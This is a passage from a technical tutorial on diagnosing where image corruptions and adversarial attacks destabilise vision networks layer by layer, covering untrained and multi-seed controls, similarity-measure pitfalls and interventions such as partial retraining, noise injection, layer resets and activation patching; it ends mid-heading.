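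If both profiles jump at the same point by a similar factor, say 3.0 in the trained network and 2.8 in the untrained copies, the architecture probably accounts for most of the jump. The jump is real and may still cause errors, but it isn't evidence that the network learned something fragile there. If only the trained network's profile jumps, the jump comes from the learned weights.

Early layers especially need to be compared with those of an untrained network, because they can give impressive results without any learning. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compared AlexNet-style networks with brain recordings. The untrained network best matched recordings from macaque primary visual cortex, while training made more difference in higher visual areas.

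The control should compare the trained network's profile with the untrained network's, rather than measure the similarity of their representations directly. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) used CKA to compare a network properly trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers scored high in both comparisons, although the filters in the other two networks looked drastically different from the properly trained network's and their features were less useful when tested with linear probes.

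### Other random seeds

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can reach the same accuracy with different representations. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues trained ten copies of each of three convolutional networks to measure this. At every layer of every copy, they computed the distance between the two representations for all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 images. They squared the correlation between two copies' distances to get an agreement score from 0 to 100%.

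Agreement was high in the first layer and fell with depth. In All-CNN-C, a nine-layer network, it dropped to 44%, although all ten copies classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The lowest agreement was 71% in a second CIFAR-10 network and 62% in AlexNet. In AlexNet, this low came in the first layer after the convolutions, and agreement recovered to 84% in the next-to-last layer, so it doesn't always fall steadily with depth.

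These percentages depend on the distance measure. For the last layer of All-CNN-C, the 44% comes from correlation distance, and Euclidean distance gives 74%. The average position of each class was much more consistent across the copies, at 88% and 95% on the same two measures. The copies differed mainly in how they arranged the images within a class, which the training objective hardly constrains.

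*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) reports the same decline with three other measures. One matches individual units between two networks, one also allows rotations, and one allows any linear mapping. Rotations aligned the networks almost as well as arbitrary linear mappings. Nearly all of the agreement appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training images), when accuracy was still low. Mehrer and colleagues also found high agreement after one epoch, but it then fell in the final layer as accuracy rose. Agreement between seeds therefore seems to depend more on the architecture and the images than on the solution the networks finally learn.

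Kapoor and colleagues also tested the networks on 17 altered versions of ImageNet. The early layers of different networks agreed about as well as on ordinary images, while the later layers diverged more. These results measure how well two networks with different seeds agree on the same images. They are not a depth profile of instability, which would require comparing one network's responses to two versions of an image.

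Agreement between networks does not determine how unstable they are. One network might group dogs by pose and another by coat colour, while noise moves no dog in either. Their agreement would be low and their instability zero. Two other networks might arrange the dogs identically, and fog might shift all the dogs in the same way in both, so agreement and instability would both be high.

Low agreement between seeds limits what a researcher can conclude from a single profile. If the arrangement of images in a late layer depends on the starting weights, the layer's sensitivity to noise may depend on them too. A peak at layer 14 could then be a property of one set of weights rather than of ResNet-50. Neither Mehrer and colleagues nor Kapoor and colleagues measured how far such a peak moves between seeds, so a researcher has to measure this for the network being studied.

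To check a profile, researchers can train several copies of the network, plot each copy's profile as a separate line and note where it peaks. If there were eight transitions, each equally likely to be the peak, three copies would agree by chance one time in 64. If the peaks are scattered over neighbouring blocks, the results may support placing the peak in the last stage, but not specifically at layer 14. Averaging the copies' profiles before looking for the peak would hide this scatter.

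Retraining is often impractical for large pretrained models. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* lists having only one copy of each network as a limitation. It also notes that its best-fitting AlexNet layer was the third, where Mehrer and colleagues had found agreement above 95% between seeds. The same argument would support an early peak in an instability profile better than a late one. An engineer who only wants to repair one deployed network doesn't need copies trained from other seeds to describe it, though they would help predict whether the repair will work on the next version.

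Differences between models are larger than differences between seeds. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) compared four large models with different architectures or training objectives. They took each image's nearest neighbour at one layer and checked how it ranked among the image's neighbours at another, with a score near 0 if the neighbours were the same and near 1 if they were shuffled. Layers at similar relative depths usually matched best, which gives some support for comparing profiles by relative depth. The exception was iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel, whose layers all resembled the early layers of the other models.

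The convolutional model, ConvNeXt, had a jagged curve. When each layer was compared with the middle one, the score was around 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7. Mahaut and Baroni ruled out sample size as the cause. ConvNeXts trained in other ways had smoother curves, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it either. A single spike in a ConvNeXt profile could therefore be normal for that model, in which case it should also appear under the harmless transformations in the benign reference.

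### A second similarity measure

CKA can drop sharply because of a few images. For a layer with one activation, CKA equals the squared correlation between the clean and corrupted values, which makes a small invented example easy to calculate:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean activation | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupted activation | −2 | −1 | 20 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the network labels an image "dog" if its value is above −0.5 and "cat" otherwise. The corruption doesn't change any label and leaves the values of four of the five images unchanged, yet CKA is 0.03.

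Davari and colleagues proved that moving part of a dataset far enough in one direction can reduce CKA to a low value. They showed the same effect in real representations, using the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network and a linear classifier fitted to it that was right for about 91% of the images. When they moved one whole class away from the others without crossing the classifier's boundaries, CKA fell towards 0, but the same classifier still got over 90% right. Moving a single image out of tens of thousands also reduced CKA substantially, although it had to move very far.

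Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce chosen patterns of CKA between layers, including a Christmas tree and a carrot. Accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% for the original network. Such shapes would not arise by accident, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications. But the experiment shows that networks with very different CKA plots can behave in nearly the same way.

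CKA can also miss a change that matters, because it gives most weight to the directions in which the representations vary most. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the low-variance directions hardly changed CKA, even though probes then did significantly worse. If the difference between two similar breeds lies in a low-variance direction, a corruption could erase that difference and leave CKA near 1.

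The first problem appears in a plot as a dip in CKA at a layer where the median relative change stays flat. Recomputing CKA without the 1% of images that moved furthest shows whether they caused the dip. To check for the second problem, one can remove the few directions with the highest variance, the same ones from both the clean and corrupted sets, and see whether a drop in CKA appears.

Another option is a measure based on nearest neighbours, but its results can differ from CKA's for reasons unrelated to outliers. If a corruption stretches long distances between images more than short ones, every image keeps the same neighbours, so a neighbour measure stays the same while CKA falls. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two representations can pass a neighbour test and fail a CKA test in this way. The trend over depth can also differ. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It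 Mean?* (2026) found that different vision models shared the most neighbours in their later layers, whereas the retrained networks above agreed most in the early ones. These results differ in both the measure and the type of comparison, so the contrast can't be attributed to the measure alone.

The *ReSi* benchmark, which Klabunde and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, tests CKA and other similarity measures on cases where the right answer is at least partly known. One test checks whether a measure rates neighbouring layers as more similar than distant ones. Another checks whether it can separate models trained with different amounts of image augmentation. A third asks whether two models with different representations also give different predictions. These are some of the results for ResNet-18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where 1 is the best possible score:

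| Measure | Ordering layers | Separating augmentation levels | Tracking different predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Jaccard similarity (shared neighbours) | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Representational similarity analysis (pairwise distances) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes (best rotation) | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

No measure was best on every test. Jaccard similarity ranked first over all the vision tests and CKA eighth, but Jaccard was much worse than CKA at ordering the layers of this network. The layer-ordering test is probably more relevant to a depth profile than the overall ranking. The low values in the last column show that none of these measures closely tracks differences in predictions.

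Small choices in how the representations are prepared also affected the scores. A version of Procrustes that doesn't rescale them to a standard size scored 0.58 instead of 0.71 on the second task and 0.10 instead of 0.24 on the third. Apart from the layer-ordering test, *ReSi* uses only the last hidden layer, and none of its tests compares clean images with corrupted ones. The benchmark therefore can't show which measure is best for a depth profile, but it gives good reasons not to rely on a single measure.

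Some versions of CKA replace the inner product with a kernel, whose width determines how strongly the score concentrates on nearby images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that results from ordinary linear CKA correlated strongly with those from a kernel width of 0.4, but much less with those from a width of 0.2. Its main finding, that a model's training objective matters most, held under a different measure. The same check applies to a depth profile. If relative change, CKA and a neighbour measure all identify the same transition, that transition is unlikely to be an artefact of the choice of measure. If they disagree, the results should report the disagreement and what each measure leaves out.

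### Strengths and single images

An average over images can hide sharp jumps. In this invented example, every image has one sudden jump in relative change, from 0.1 to 0.5, but each at a different recording point:

| Image | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
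| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The mean rises in a straight line with a largest growth factor of 2, but each image has one growth factor of 5 and three of exactly 1. A reader who saw only the mean would conclude that errors build up gradually, which doesn't happen in any of the four images. Plotting the median wouldn't solve the problem, because here it equals the mean at points 1, 3 and 5.

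The spread across images hints at the jumps. At point 3, two images are at 0.1 and two at 0.5, with none near the mean of 0.3, so a violin plot would have two bulges. Drawing a thin line for each of about 30 randomly chosen images shows the jumps directly. A histogram of where each image has its largest growth factor summarizes the whole set.

Shifting each image's profile so that the jumps line up, and then averaging again, produces a peak even from random fluctuations, because it lines up whatever happened to be largest in each profile. If the images are perturbed with random noise, one noisy copy of each image can be used to find the jump and a second copy, with fresh noise of the same strength, to measure it. If the jump was a fluctuation, it will mostly disappear in the second copy.

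There is some evidence that real images differ in this way. When Mahaut and Baroni trained probes on ConvNeXt to recognize single classes, different classes were easiest to recognize at different layers. For pizza, accuracy reached 100% early, fell to 50% for a few layers and later spiked again. They tested on a tenth of the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 photographs per class, so each class probably had about five test photographs. Some of the jumps could be due to chance, but ViT and iGPT gave smoother curves under the same test.

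Averaging over strengths causes the same problem. At one layer, an image might have relative changes of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.48 and 0.50 at five severities of fog, while for another image the same jump occurs between severities 2 and 3. Their mean rises in two smaller steps, and the mean over hundreds of images could rise smoothly. Each strength therefore needs its own curve, preferably on a logarithmic axis, where curves with the same shape run parallel. If the peak moves from the last stage at severity 1 to the first stage at severity 5, any claim about the unstable layer must include the severity.

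If a single image's score depends on a comparison set, changing the set can change the score. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) scored how similarly different models represent each image, after fitting transformations to align the models. For animal photographs, the scores after fitting on animals alone had little relation to the scores after fitting on everything else. Relative change avoids this problem because it uses only an image and its changed copy.

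### Images that fail and images that survive

The last comparison is between images whose label changes and images that keep their label under the same corruption at the same strength. Images that the network misclassifies without corruption belong in a third group, since there is no correct prediction for the corruption to change.

Suppose the failing images have an average relative change of 0.40 at point 4 and 0.80 at point 5, and the surviving ones have 0.39 and 0.45. The jump at point 4 affects both groups about equally, even though it would look important in the combined profile. The groups separate at point 5, so the transition from point 4 to point 5 is the better candidate for where processing breaks down. The groups will nearly always differ at the last points, because a label can't change unless the label scores do, so the informative point is the first one where they separate.

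Even that separation can mislead, because the two groups contain different images. A slight corruption can make the network fail on an image it barely classified correctly, and such an image may also be unusual in ways that affect its profile. One remedy is to pair each failing image with a surviving one from the same class that had a similar gap between its top two label scores before the corruption.

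For random noise, comparing noisy copies of the same image is better still. Suppose the researcher makes 20 copies of one photograph with the same noise strength, and the label changes for 8 of them. The difference between the average profiles of those 8 and the other 12 can't come from the photograph's difficulty, because all the copies come from the same photograph. This doesn't work for JPEG compression, which gives the same result every time, or for images where the label changes for every copy or for none.

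Similar profiles in the two groups don't fully rule out a layer as the source of the failures, because distance doesn't measure direction. The readouts' score gap may still separate the groups, but only an intervention can establish that the layer causes the failures.

### A short checklist

1. Plot the profile of an untrained copy alongside the trained one, after setting its batch normalization values.
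2. Train at least three copies with different seeds and mark where each one peaks, or limit the claim to the one network tested.
3. Repeat the profile with a second type of measure, and recompute CKA without the images that moved furthest.
4. Plot each strength separately.
5. Draw individual images as lines and count where their largest jumps occur.
6. Compare failing and surviving images, matched by class and clean score gap or drawn from noisy copies of the same photograph.

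In addition to the dimensions, lengths, benign range and recording details described earlier, a published profile should come with at least the following:

- the exact model and weights, the number of seeds, and the number of images
- every strength tested and the accuracy at each one
- the curve for the untrained network
- separate curves for the images that failed and those that survived
- the formula for each measure, including any rescaling or kernel width, and the result from a second measure even if it disagrees

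## Testing whether an unstable layer causes the failure

A late layer can show the largest change in a depth profile because it amplifies disturbances, or because an early layer has already disturbed its input. Suppose a corruption causes a relative change of 0.10 in the early part of a network, the late part multiplies this by 6, and the label flips whenever the final change exceeds 0.50. The profile jumps at the late layers, and the final change of 0.60 makes the network fail. Halving either the early change or the late growth factor would reduce the final change to 0.30 and prevent the failure. If only the early change were halved, the profile would still jump by a factor of 6 at the late layers.

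The appearance of a failure is the depth at which a profile or readout first shows it clearly. An origin is any part of the network that would have to behave differently to prevent the failure. Both parts of the network in the example fit this definition, so a failure can have more than one origin.

A profile shows only where a failure appears. To find where it originates, researchers have to change something inside the network and observe the output. They can retrain some layers, add noise to activations, reset a layer's weights or restore clean activations.

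### Large changes with the same answer

A useful first check is whether the instability affects the output. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, using models that answer questions about images. Their main results are for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model. They shifted, cropped, scaled and rotated the images, or pasted text over them, and compared representations at the final transformer layer.

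Adding text such as "Answer is X" lowered the cosine similarity between the original and changed representations of the last prompt token to 0.866 (an angle of 30 degrees). Shifts and crops left it at around 0.99 (about 8 degrees). Yet the text changed the model's answer in only 19.2% of trials, and shifts changed it in 6.2%. The answer therefore usually stayed the same after a large change in the representation, and sometimes changed after a small one.

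The two sets of figures are not perfectly comparable, because the 0.866 comes from open-ended prompts and the answers come from multiple-choice prompts, which kept the prompt representations more stable. The average similarity also includes the trials in which the answer changed. A pasted answer is also hardly a neutral corruption. Random strings in the same boxes changed 6.4% of answers and empty boxes 4.3%, so the model was mostly responding to the meaning of the text. Even so, a large change in the last layer is not enough to establish a failure, and an intervention should be judged by its effect on the output.

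### Retraining part of the network

In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked images, with new attacks computed as its weights change. Training only some layers this way can show which ones need to change for the network to become robust. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, did this with two ResNets and two VGGs. They divided each network into six modules, mostly where the feature maps shrink. They then gave some modules new random weights and retrained them while keeping the rest frozen.

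On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the early modules of an ordinary network made it more robust, but retraining only the late modules did not. Retraining the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy.

In a finer version of the experiment, Siddiqui and Breuel moved the cut-off through ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The first layer gave the largest gain, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers. No single layer was responsible for most of the robustness. They also tried every combination of the network's modules to check whether an early and a late module together did better than a single block of early ones, but the early modules still mattered most.

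The middle modules were more important on ImageNet, where Siddiqui and Breuel tested only ResNet-50 and used a single-step form of adversarial training that takes less compute. Robustness was still poor when they left the first two modules out of the retraining, but retraining only those two wasn't enough. They suggest this is partly because most of the weights are in later modules. The later modules also mattered more on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, than on CIFAR-10. They point to Imagenette's larger objects, which require features that cover more of the image. Their conclusion that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient therefore fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet.

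Some of these results could be a side effect of retraining, because the frozen layers were trained with the old version of the retrained layers and any replacement may disrupt them. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* (Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow, 2022) controlled for this by retraining the same layers twice, once on clean images and once on attacked ones. An adversarially trained ResNet had 48.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Retraining its first convolution on clean images reduced this to 13.4%, while retraining it on attacked images left it at 46.8%. Most of the drop was therefore due to the type of training rather than the replacement itself.

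They also varied which part they trained first, then froze that part while retraining the other. The next table gives the ResNet's accuracy under attack, in percent. "Normal" means trained on clean images, and "robust" means trained on attacked images.

| Early part ends after | Normal early part first, then robust late part | Robust late part first, then normal early part | Robust early part first, then normal late part | Normal late part first, then robust early part |
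|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 47.59 | 13.44 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Stage 1 | 43.10 | 0.21 | 1.43 | 13.58 |
| Stage 2 | 17.45 | 0.00 | 12.47 | 29.83 |
| Stage 3 | did not learn | 0.05 | 29.34 | 45.81 |

The first two columns of results both combine a normal early part with a robust late part, and differ only in which part is trained first. Late layers trained second can adapt to a normal first convolution and lose almost no robustness, but accuracy drops to 13.44% if they are trained first and can't adapt. So a normally trained first convolution doesn't prevent a network from being robust. The low accuracy mainly shows that robust late layers depend on the inputs they were trained with. The same applies to the whole first stage, where accuracy is 43.10% when the late layers are trained second and 0.21% when they are trained first.

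The last two columns show that a robust early part isn't enough either. With two robust stages frozen, a normally trained late part reached only 12.47%, presumably because it learned fragile features of its own. Retraining the first two stages to suit a normally trained late part that was kept frozen gave 29.83%, because the early layers could learn to avoid passing on inputs that the late part handles badly, but it lowered clean accuracy from 94.5% to 52.0%. Repairing the early layers can evidently compensate for a weakness in later ones, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the weakness was in the layers that were retrained.

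Bakiskan and colleagues let the stored batch normalization averages in the frozen layers keep updating because training suffered otherwise, so those layers weren't completely fixed. This affects all four columns and probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between 43.10% and 0.21%.

These results partly disagree with those of Siddiqui and Breuel, who got poor robustness on ImageNet when they left roughly the same early part unchanged, though the dataset and training method also differed. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) measured individual features and reached an intermediate conclusion. Second-layer features were less robust in a standard network than in an adversarially trained one, but this didn't rule out building a robust network on top of them. The difference was clearer in higher layers, where fragile features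 could become the bottleneck.

### Early causes and late peaks

The retraining results need not conflict with the late peaks that Yun and colleagues measured in most of their attacked networks, because retraining tests which layers can prevent the failure and the peak marks where the change grows fastest. In the opening example, repairing an early layer prevents the failure but leaves the late peak where it was.

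Siddiqui and Breuel also compared activations from clean and attacked images after each of the four stages of a ResNet-50. They took 100 activation vectors from each of 1,000 images and plotted them in two dimensions. The clean and attacked vectors already had different distributions after the first stage, and after the fourth they hardly overlapped. In an adversarially trained network, the two distributions were similar at every stage. Plots like these can distort distances, but three different plotting methods showed the same pattern.

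If a failure starts in the early layers and appears in the late ones, we would expect an early difference that grows with depth. But this pattern doesn't prove that the failure started early. Any change to the image passes through the early layers, so they would show a small difference even if they worked correctly and the late layers amplified it too much.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) gives some evidence for the second possibility. It used linear probes on the intermediate layers of a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10. When an attack made the network choose a wrong class, the intermediate probes still mostly gave the original class, and the wrong class became probable only in the very last layers. Early layers could be fooled by attacks aimed at their own probes, but not by attacks on the final output. Attacks on a particular layer's probe mainly affected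 that layer and its neighbours. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports the same pattern in the same architecture and dataset, so it adds little independent support.

A linear probe could still identify the class from the early layers' output, so an early origin can't mean that those layers lost the information. However, the next layer's weights differ from the probe's and may pick up a part of the change that the probe ignores. This would also explain why Bakiskan and colleagues could train robust late layers on top of an ordinary first stage. The first stage kept the information, and the late layers had to learn to use it without amplifying the rest.

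### Adding noise inside the network

Researchers can also leave the image unchanged and add increasing amounts of random noise to one layer's activations until the label changes. A layer where little noise is enough isn't necessarily the weak point, because noise added early passes through more layers. Suppose each layer of a 12-layer network multiplies any change by 1.5. Noise added after layer 2 grows by a factor of about 58 before the output, and noise added after layer 10 grows by a factor of 2.25. The early layer seems about 26 times more sensitive, although all the layers behave identically.

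Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, studied this kind of growth mathematically. They moved an input along a curved path, such as a circle, and measured how long the corresponding path was at each layer. For a random network that sets negative values to zero, the expected length after d layers is at least

(C × σ × √(k / (k + 1)))^d × the length of the input path

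Here k is the number of units per layer, σ sets the typical size of the weights, and C is a constant. The bound grows exponentially with depth if the quantity raised to the power d is greater than 1. Width has little effect, since the square root is already 0.995 for k = 100, but larger weights produce faster growth. The proof covers fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. In experiments, the paths also got longer in a convolutional network, except at pooling layers, where they got shorter.

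Raghu and colleagues then added noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the early layers, as they expected from the growth with depth. Because they changed the weights and not the activations, the experiment shows only how precisely each layer's weights need to be set. With either kind of noise, an early layer may appear sensitive only because so many layers come after it.

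One way to correct for this is to measure how far the noise moves the last representation. If noise added at layer 2 flips the same share of labels as noise added at layer 10 when both move the last representation by the same distance, then layer 2 appears more sensitive because the noise grows as it passes through later layers. If the noise from layer 2 flips more labels at the same distance, it must be moving the last representation in more damaging directions.

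Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, added noise to activations throughout the network:

noisy activations = ordinary activations + σξ

In this formula, ξ is a fresh random vector for each layer, and σ is now the strength of the noise rather than the weight scale. An image's escape noise is the smallest σ at which the originally predicted class wins in no more than half of many repeated runs. At σ = 0.2, a ResNet-18 kept its label for a typical CIFAR-10 horse but switched to classes such as bird or airplane for a less typical one. Images had lower escape noise on average when more of the training labels were random.

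With very strong noise, the prediction no longer depends on the image. Ren and colleagues show that each layer's activations can be written as σv + r, where σ is the noise strength, v depends on the noise, and r is bounded. As σ increases, σv becomes much larger than r, and the distribution of predictions depends only on the model. In models with a backdoor, those predictions were concentrated on the attacker's chosen class. Strong noise is therefore useful for detecting backdoors, but only weak noise is relevant to finding which layer fails on a foggy photograph.

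This method adds noise after every layer at once, so even weak noise doesn't isolate the effect of any one layer. A version for depth profiles would need to add noise at one recording point at a time and adjust σ to the size of the activations there, since noise of 0.2 is large for activations around 0.1 and negligible for activations around 50.

Injected noise may also differ greatly from the change a real corruption causes at that depth. A ResNet-50's first stage has 802,816 activations, but its input has only 150,528 pixel values, so small changes to the input can move those activations in at most 150,528 independent directions, or 18.75% of the total. On average, at least 81% of the squared length of random noise lies outside those directions. A layer might therefore tolerate this noise well and still be sensitive to blur, or the reverse.

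Ren and colleagues found that the result can depend on where noise is added. They removed all the images of one CIFAR-10 class and replaced them with half the images of another, so both labels applied to the same kind of image. Increasing the noise in the activations gradually moved predictions from one label to the other, but noise in the pixels or the weights didn't do this consistently.

Researchers can test whether the direction of a corruption's effect on a layer matters by comparing it with random noise of the same length. If fog moves the layer's activations by a length of 8, they add random noise of length 8 to that layer's activations on clean images. If fog changes the predicted labels but the noise doesn't, something about the direction of fog's effect is responsible, rather than general fragility in the layer.

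### Resetting a layer

In a layer reset, the researcher replaces one layer's trained weights with untrained ones and tests the network without retraining it. If accuracy barely changes, the network wasn't relying much on what that layer had learned. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) found that resetting some layers reduced accuracy much more than resetting others, and Siddiqui and Breuel reproduced the result for clean images.

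They then measured how resetting layers affected robustness to adversarial attacks. Resetting early layers of a normally trained ResNet-50 tended to make it significantly more robust on CIFAR-10, and no reset made it significantly less robust. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was very sensitive to resets of its early layers, which suggests that much of its robustness depended on what those layers had learned. On ImageNet, early resets still tended to improve robustness, but the results were harder to interpret because resets reduced clean accuracy much more.

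This is consistent with an early origin for the failure, but a reset changes more than the suspected flaw. Attacks depend on the exact weights, so an attack computed for the original network may fail on the reset one only because the weights have changed. A fair comparison requires computing new attacks after every reset and measuring accuracy on clean images, since a less accurate network may resist attacks only by ignoring much of the image.

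A reset that does little damage can be equally misleading. It means the network can manage without that layer's learned weights, but the layer may still pass on a disturbance or add to it. In a residual block, resetting the weights in the learned part may have little effect if its output F(x) is small compared with the input x. Two blocks may also do the same work, so that resetting either one is harmless but resetting both is not.

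### Restoring clean activations

Activation patching doesn't change the weights. It starts from failed images and restores some of their clean activations, so it is the most direct test of whether a change at a given layer contributes to those failures. The procedure for an image classifier is as follows:

1. Select images that the network classifies correctly when clean and incorrectly when corrupted.
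2. Run each clean image and save its activations.
3. Run the corrupted copy, replace some of its activations at one layer with the clean ones, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Record how often the correct label returns.
5. Repeat this at every layer, replacing a comparable set of activations each time.

The set of restored activations has to be smaller than the whole layer. In a feed-forward network, the complete representation at one depth determines the output, so replacing all of it with the clean version returns the clean label at every depth, and a recovery rate of 100% would only show that the code works. In a ResNet, one could restore the output of a single block's learned part, F(x), and leave the x it is added to corrupted. In a vision transformer, one could restore only the class token or the patches in one region of the image.

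Restoring the class token near the end of the network can also be misleading. By then the token contains most of the answer, so restoring it will bring back the correct label even if the late blocks did nothing wrong. To check for this, the researcher can insert the class token from a clean photograph of another class. If the network switches to that class, the inserted token is supplying the answer and not just undoing the damage.

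*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* also applied patching to the language models it tested with typos, using two controls that would work equally well for images. Restoring all layers together gave a ceiling on recovery, and inserting random noise gave a floor. The study treated a model's patching results as exploratory if its ceiling was below 80%, as it was for three of the five main models.

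In the two models that met the criterion, early layers restored the most correct answers, with recovery peaking in layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 of Llama-3-8B. The failures became visible in much later layers. At each layer, the study compared how far the errors had moved the representations of failing and surviving examples. In Phi-3.5, the two groups were almost the same through layer 14 for most types of error, began to separate around layer 20 and differed most in layers 28 to 32.

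Layers that changed more tended to show less recovery when restored, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.88, so choosing the layer with the largest change would have been a poor way to find where restoring helped. However, neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation is based on the equivalent of only about three to five independent observations.

The controls also affect how large the differences look. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, recovered 73.1% of failures in the early third of its layers, 71.1% in the middle third and 42.3% in the last. Its ceiling was 85.0%, but random patches also recovered 20.5%. Recovery can be rescaled to account for both:

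adjusted recovery = (recovery − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This gives 82%, 78% and 34%. The late layers still do worst, but any disturbance to the failed run could have produced much of their 42.3%.

These results are for language models, and patching an image classifier could produce a different pattern. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token uses stored values from the prompt at every layer. If the patch covers only the prompt at layer 20, new tokens still use the corrupted values from the layers before it. A patch at layer 2 leaves far fewer corrupted values, which is one possible reason for the early advantage. That reason wouldn't apply to an image classifier, because it computes its label in a single pass.

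In the reverse patch, the researcher inserts corrupted activations into a clean run and checks whether the label becomes wrong. If restoring F(x) in one block fixes 60% of failures, that block's change was necessary for many of them. If inserting the same block's corrupted F(x) into clean runs causes few errors, the change wasn't sufficient by itself, and the network fails only when other parts change too. Noise, blur and compression are the easiest corruptions to test this way. A shift or rotation moves objects, so the clean and corrupted activations no longer correspond.

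### Asking what any later layer could do

All the interventions above depend on the network's existing later layers or on how those layers were retrained. *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) instead examines how robust the best possible later layers could be. It treats the first layers of a network as a fixed function f and looks for collisions, in which an attacker changes two images from different classes so that f gives the same features for both. No classifier that uses those features can then classify both changed images correctly.

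For images u and v, the relevant quantity is the smallest budget that makes a collision possible:

ε(u, v) = the minimum of max(distance from u to u′, distance from v to v′), over all u′ and v′ with f(u′) = f(v′)

A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. If f is injective, f(u′) = f(v′) only when u′ and v′ are the same image. The attacker then has to move both originals to a common point, which takes a perturbation of half the distance between them, the same as without f. Every injective layer therefore counts as perfectly robust in this framework.

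A small invented example shows what this leaves out. Each image has two values, the first irrelevant to its class and the second separating the classes. Let u = (0, 0) and v = (0, 10).

| Function f | Budget for a collision | Budget after projection onto one value |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both values | 5 | 3.5 |
| Multiplies the irrelevant value by 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 |
| Keeps only the irrelevant value | 0 | 0 |

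The second function can multiply a disturbance by 1,000, which would make it look very unstable in a depth profile. But it is injective, and a later layer could divide by 1,000, so it has the same budget as the first function. Only the third function destroys the information about the class.

The random projection that Wang and Cullina add distinguishes the first two functions. In the last column of the example, the projection is the sum of the two features. With the first function, the attacker needs a budget of about 3.5. With the second, the huge irrelevant value dominates the sum, and a tiny change to it can cancel the difference between the classes. A layer that stretches irrelevant directions therefore scores worse on the projected test, even if a later layer could in theory undo the stretching.

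In the original framework, all vulnerability comes from layers that reduce the number of dimensions. Bhagoji and colleagues tested this on small two-class problems with handwritten digits and clothing images. They found that both linear layers that reduced dimensions and the step that sets negative values to zero could make the features less robust. The projected version can also detect weaknesses in wide early layers, but its result depends on how many dimensions remain. A random projection differs from a trained later layer, and training may have made the later layers insensitive to the directions that the early ones stretch.

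### Matching the test to the profile

Patching and noise injection need no training, so it makes sense to start with them. Layer resets are equally quick but harder to interpret. Retraining takes much longer, and it requires a same-mode control and preferably both training orders. For any of these tests, it is advisable to choose the most promising layer on one set of images and measure its effect on another, because using the same images for both would exaggerate the effect.

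The following table lists a rival explanation for each of the four profile shapes and a test that could distinguish between the two explanations. All the patches are partial, for the reason given earlier.

| Profile shape | Likely first explanation | Rival explanation | Test and how to interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early jump that persists | Early layers damage features that the network needs. | The change is large but has little effect on the output. | Restore the early blocks' learned outputs. Recovery well above the random-patch floor supports early damage. |
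| Early jump that fades | Later layers remove the disturbance. | The small remaining change still decides the label. | Add random noise of the same length at the last recording point. If it flips far fewer labels than the corruption does, the remaining change has a damaging direction. |
| Steady growth | Many layers each add some error. | One early error grows as it passes through the later layers. | Restore one block's learned output at a time. Moderate recovery at many blocks supports accumulation, and high recovery only at early blocks supports a single source. |
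| Late jump | The late layers are fragile. | The late layers amplify an unusual input from the early ones. | Restore early and late blocks' learned outputs separately. If only early patches work, retrain the early part with a same-mode control. If both work, the failure probably has more than one origin. |

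## Repairing and monitoring a network by depth

When an intervention points to one part of a network, an engineer can retrain only that part. If retraining isn't an option, the engineer can check the layers' activations while the network is in use and set aside images that the network probably gets wrong. Retraining one part is only worthwhile if it works about as well as retraining everything, and a monitor that reads intermediate layers should do better than a simpler one that reads only the final label scores.

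### Retraining one block

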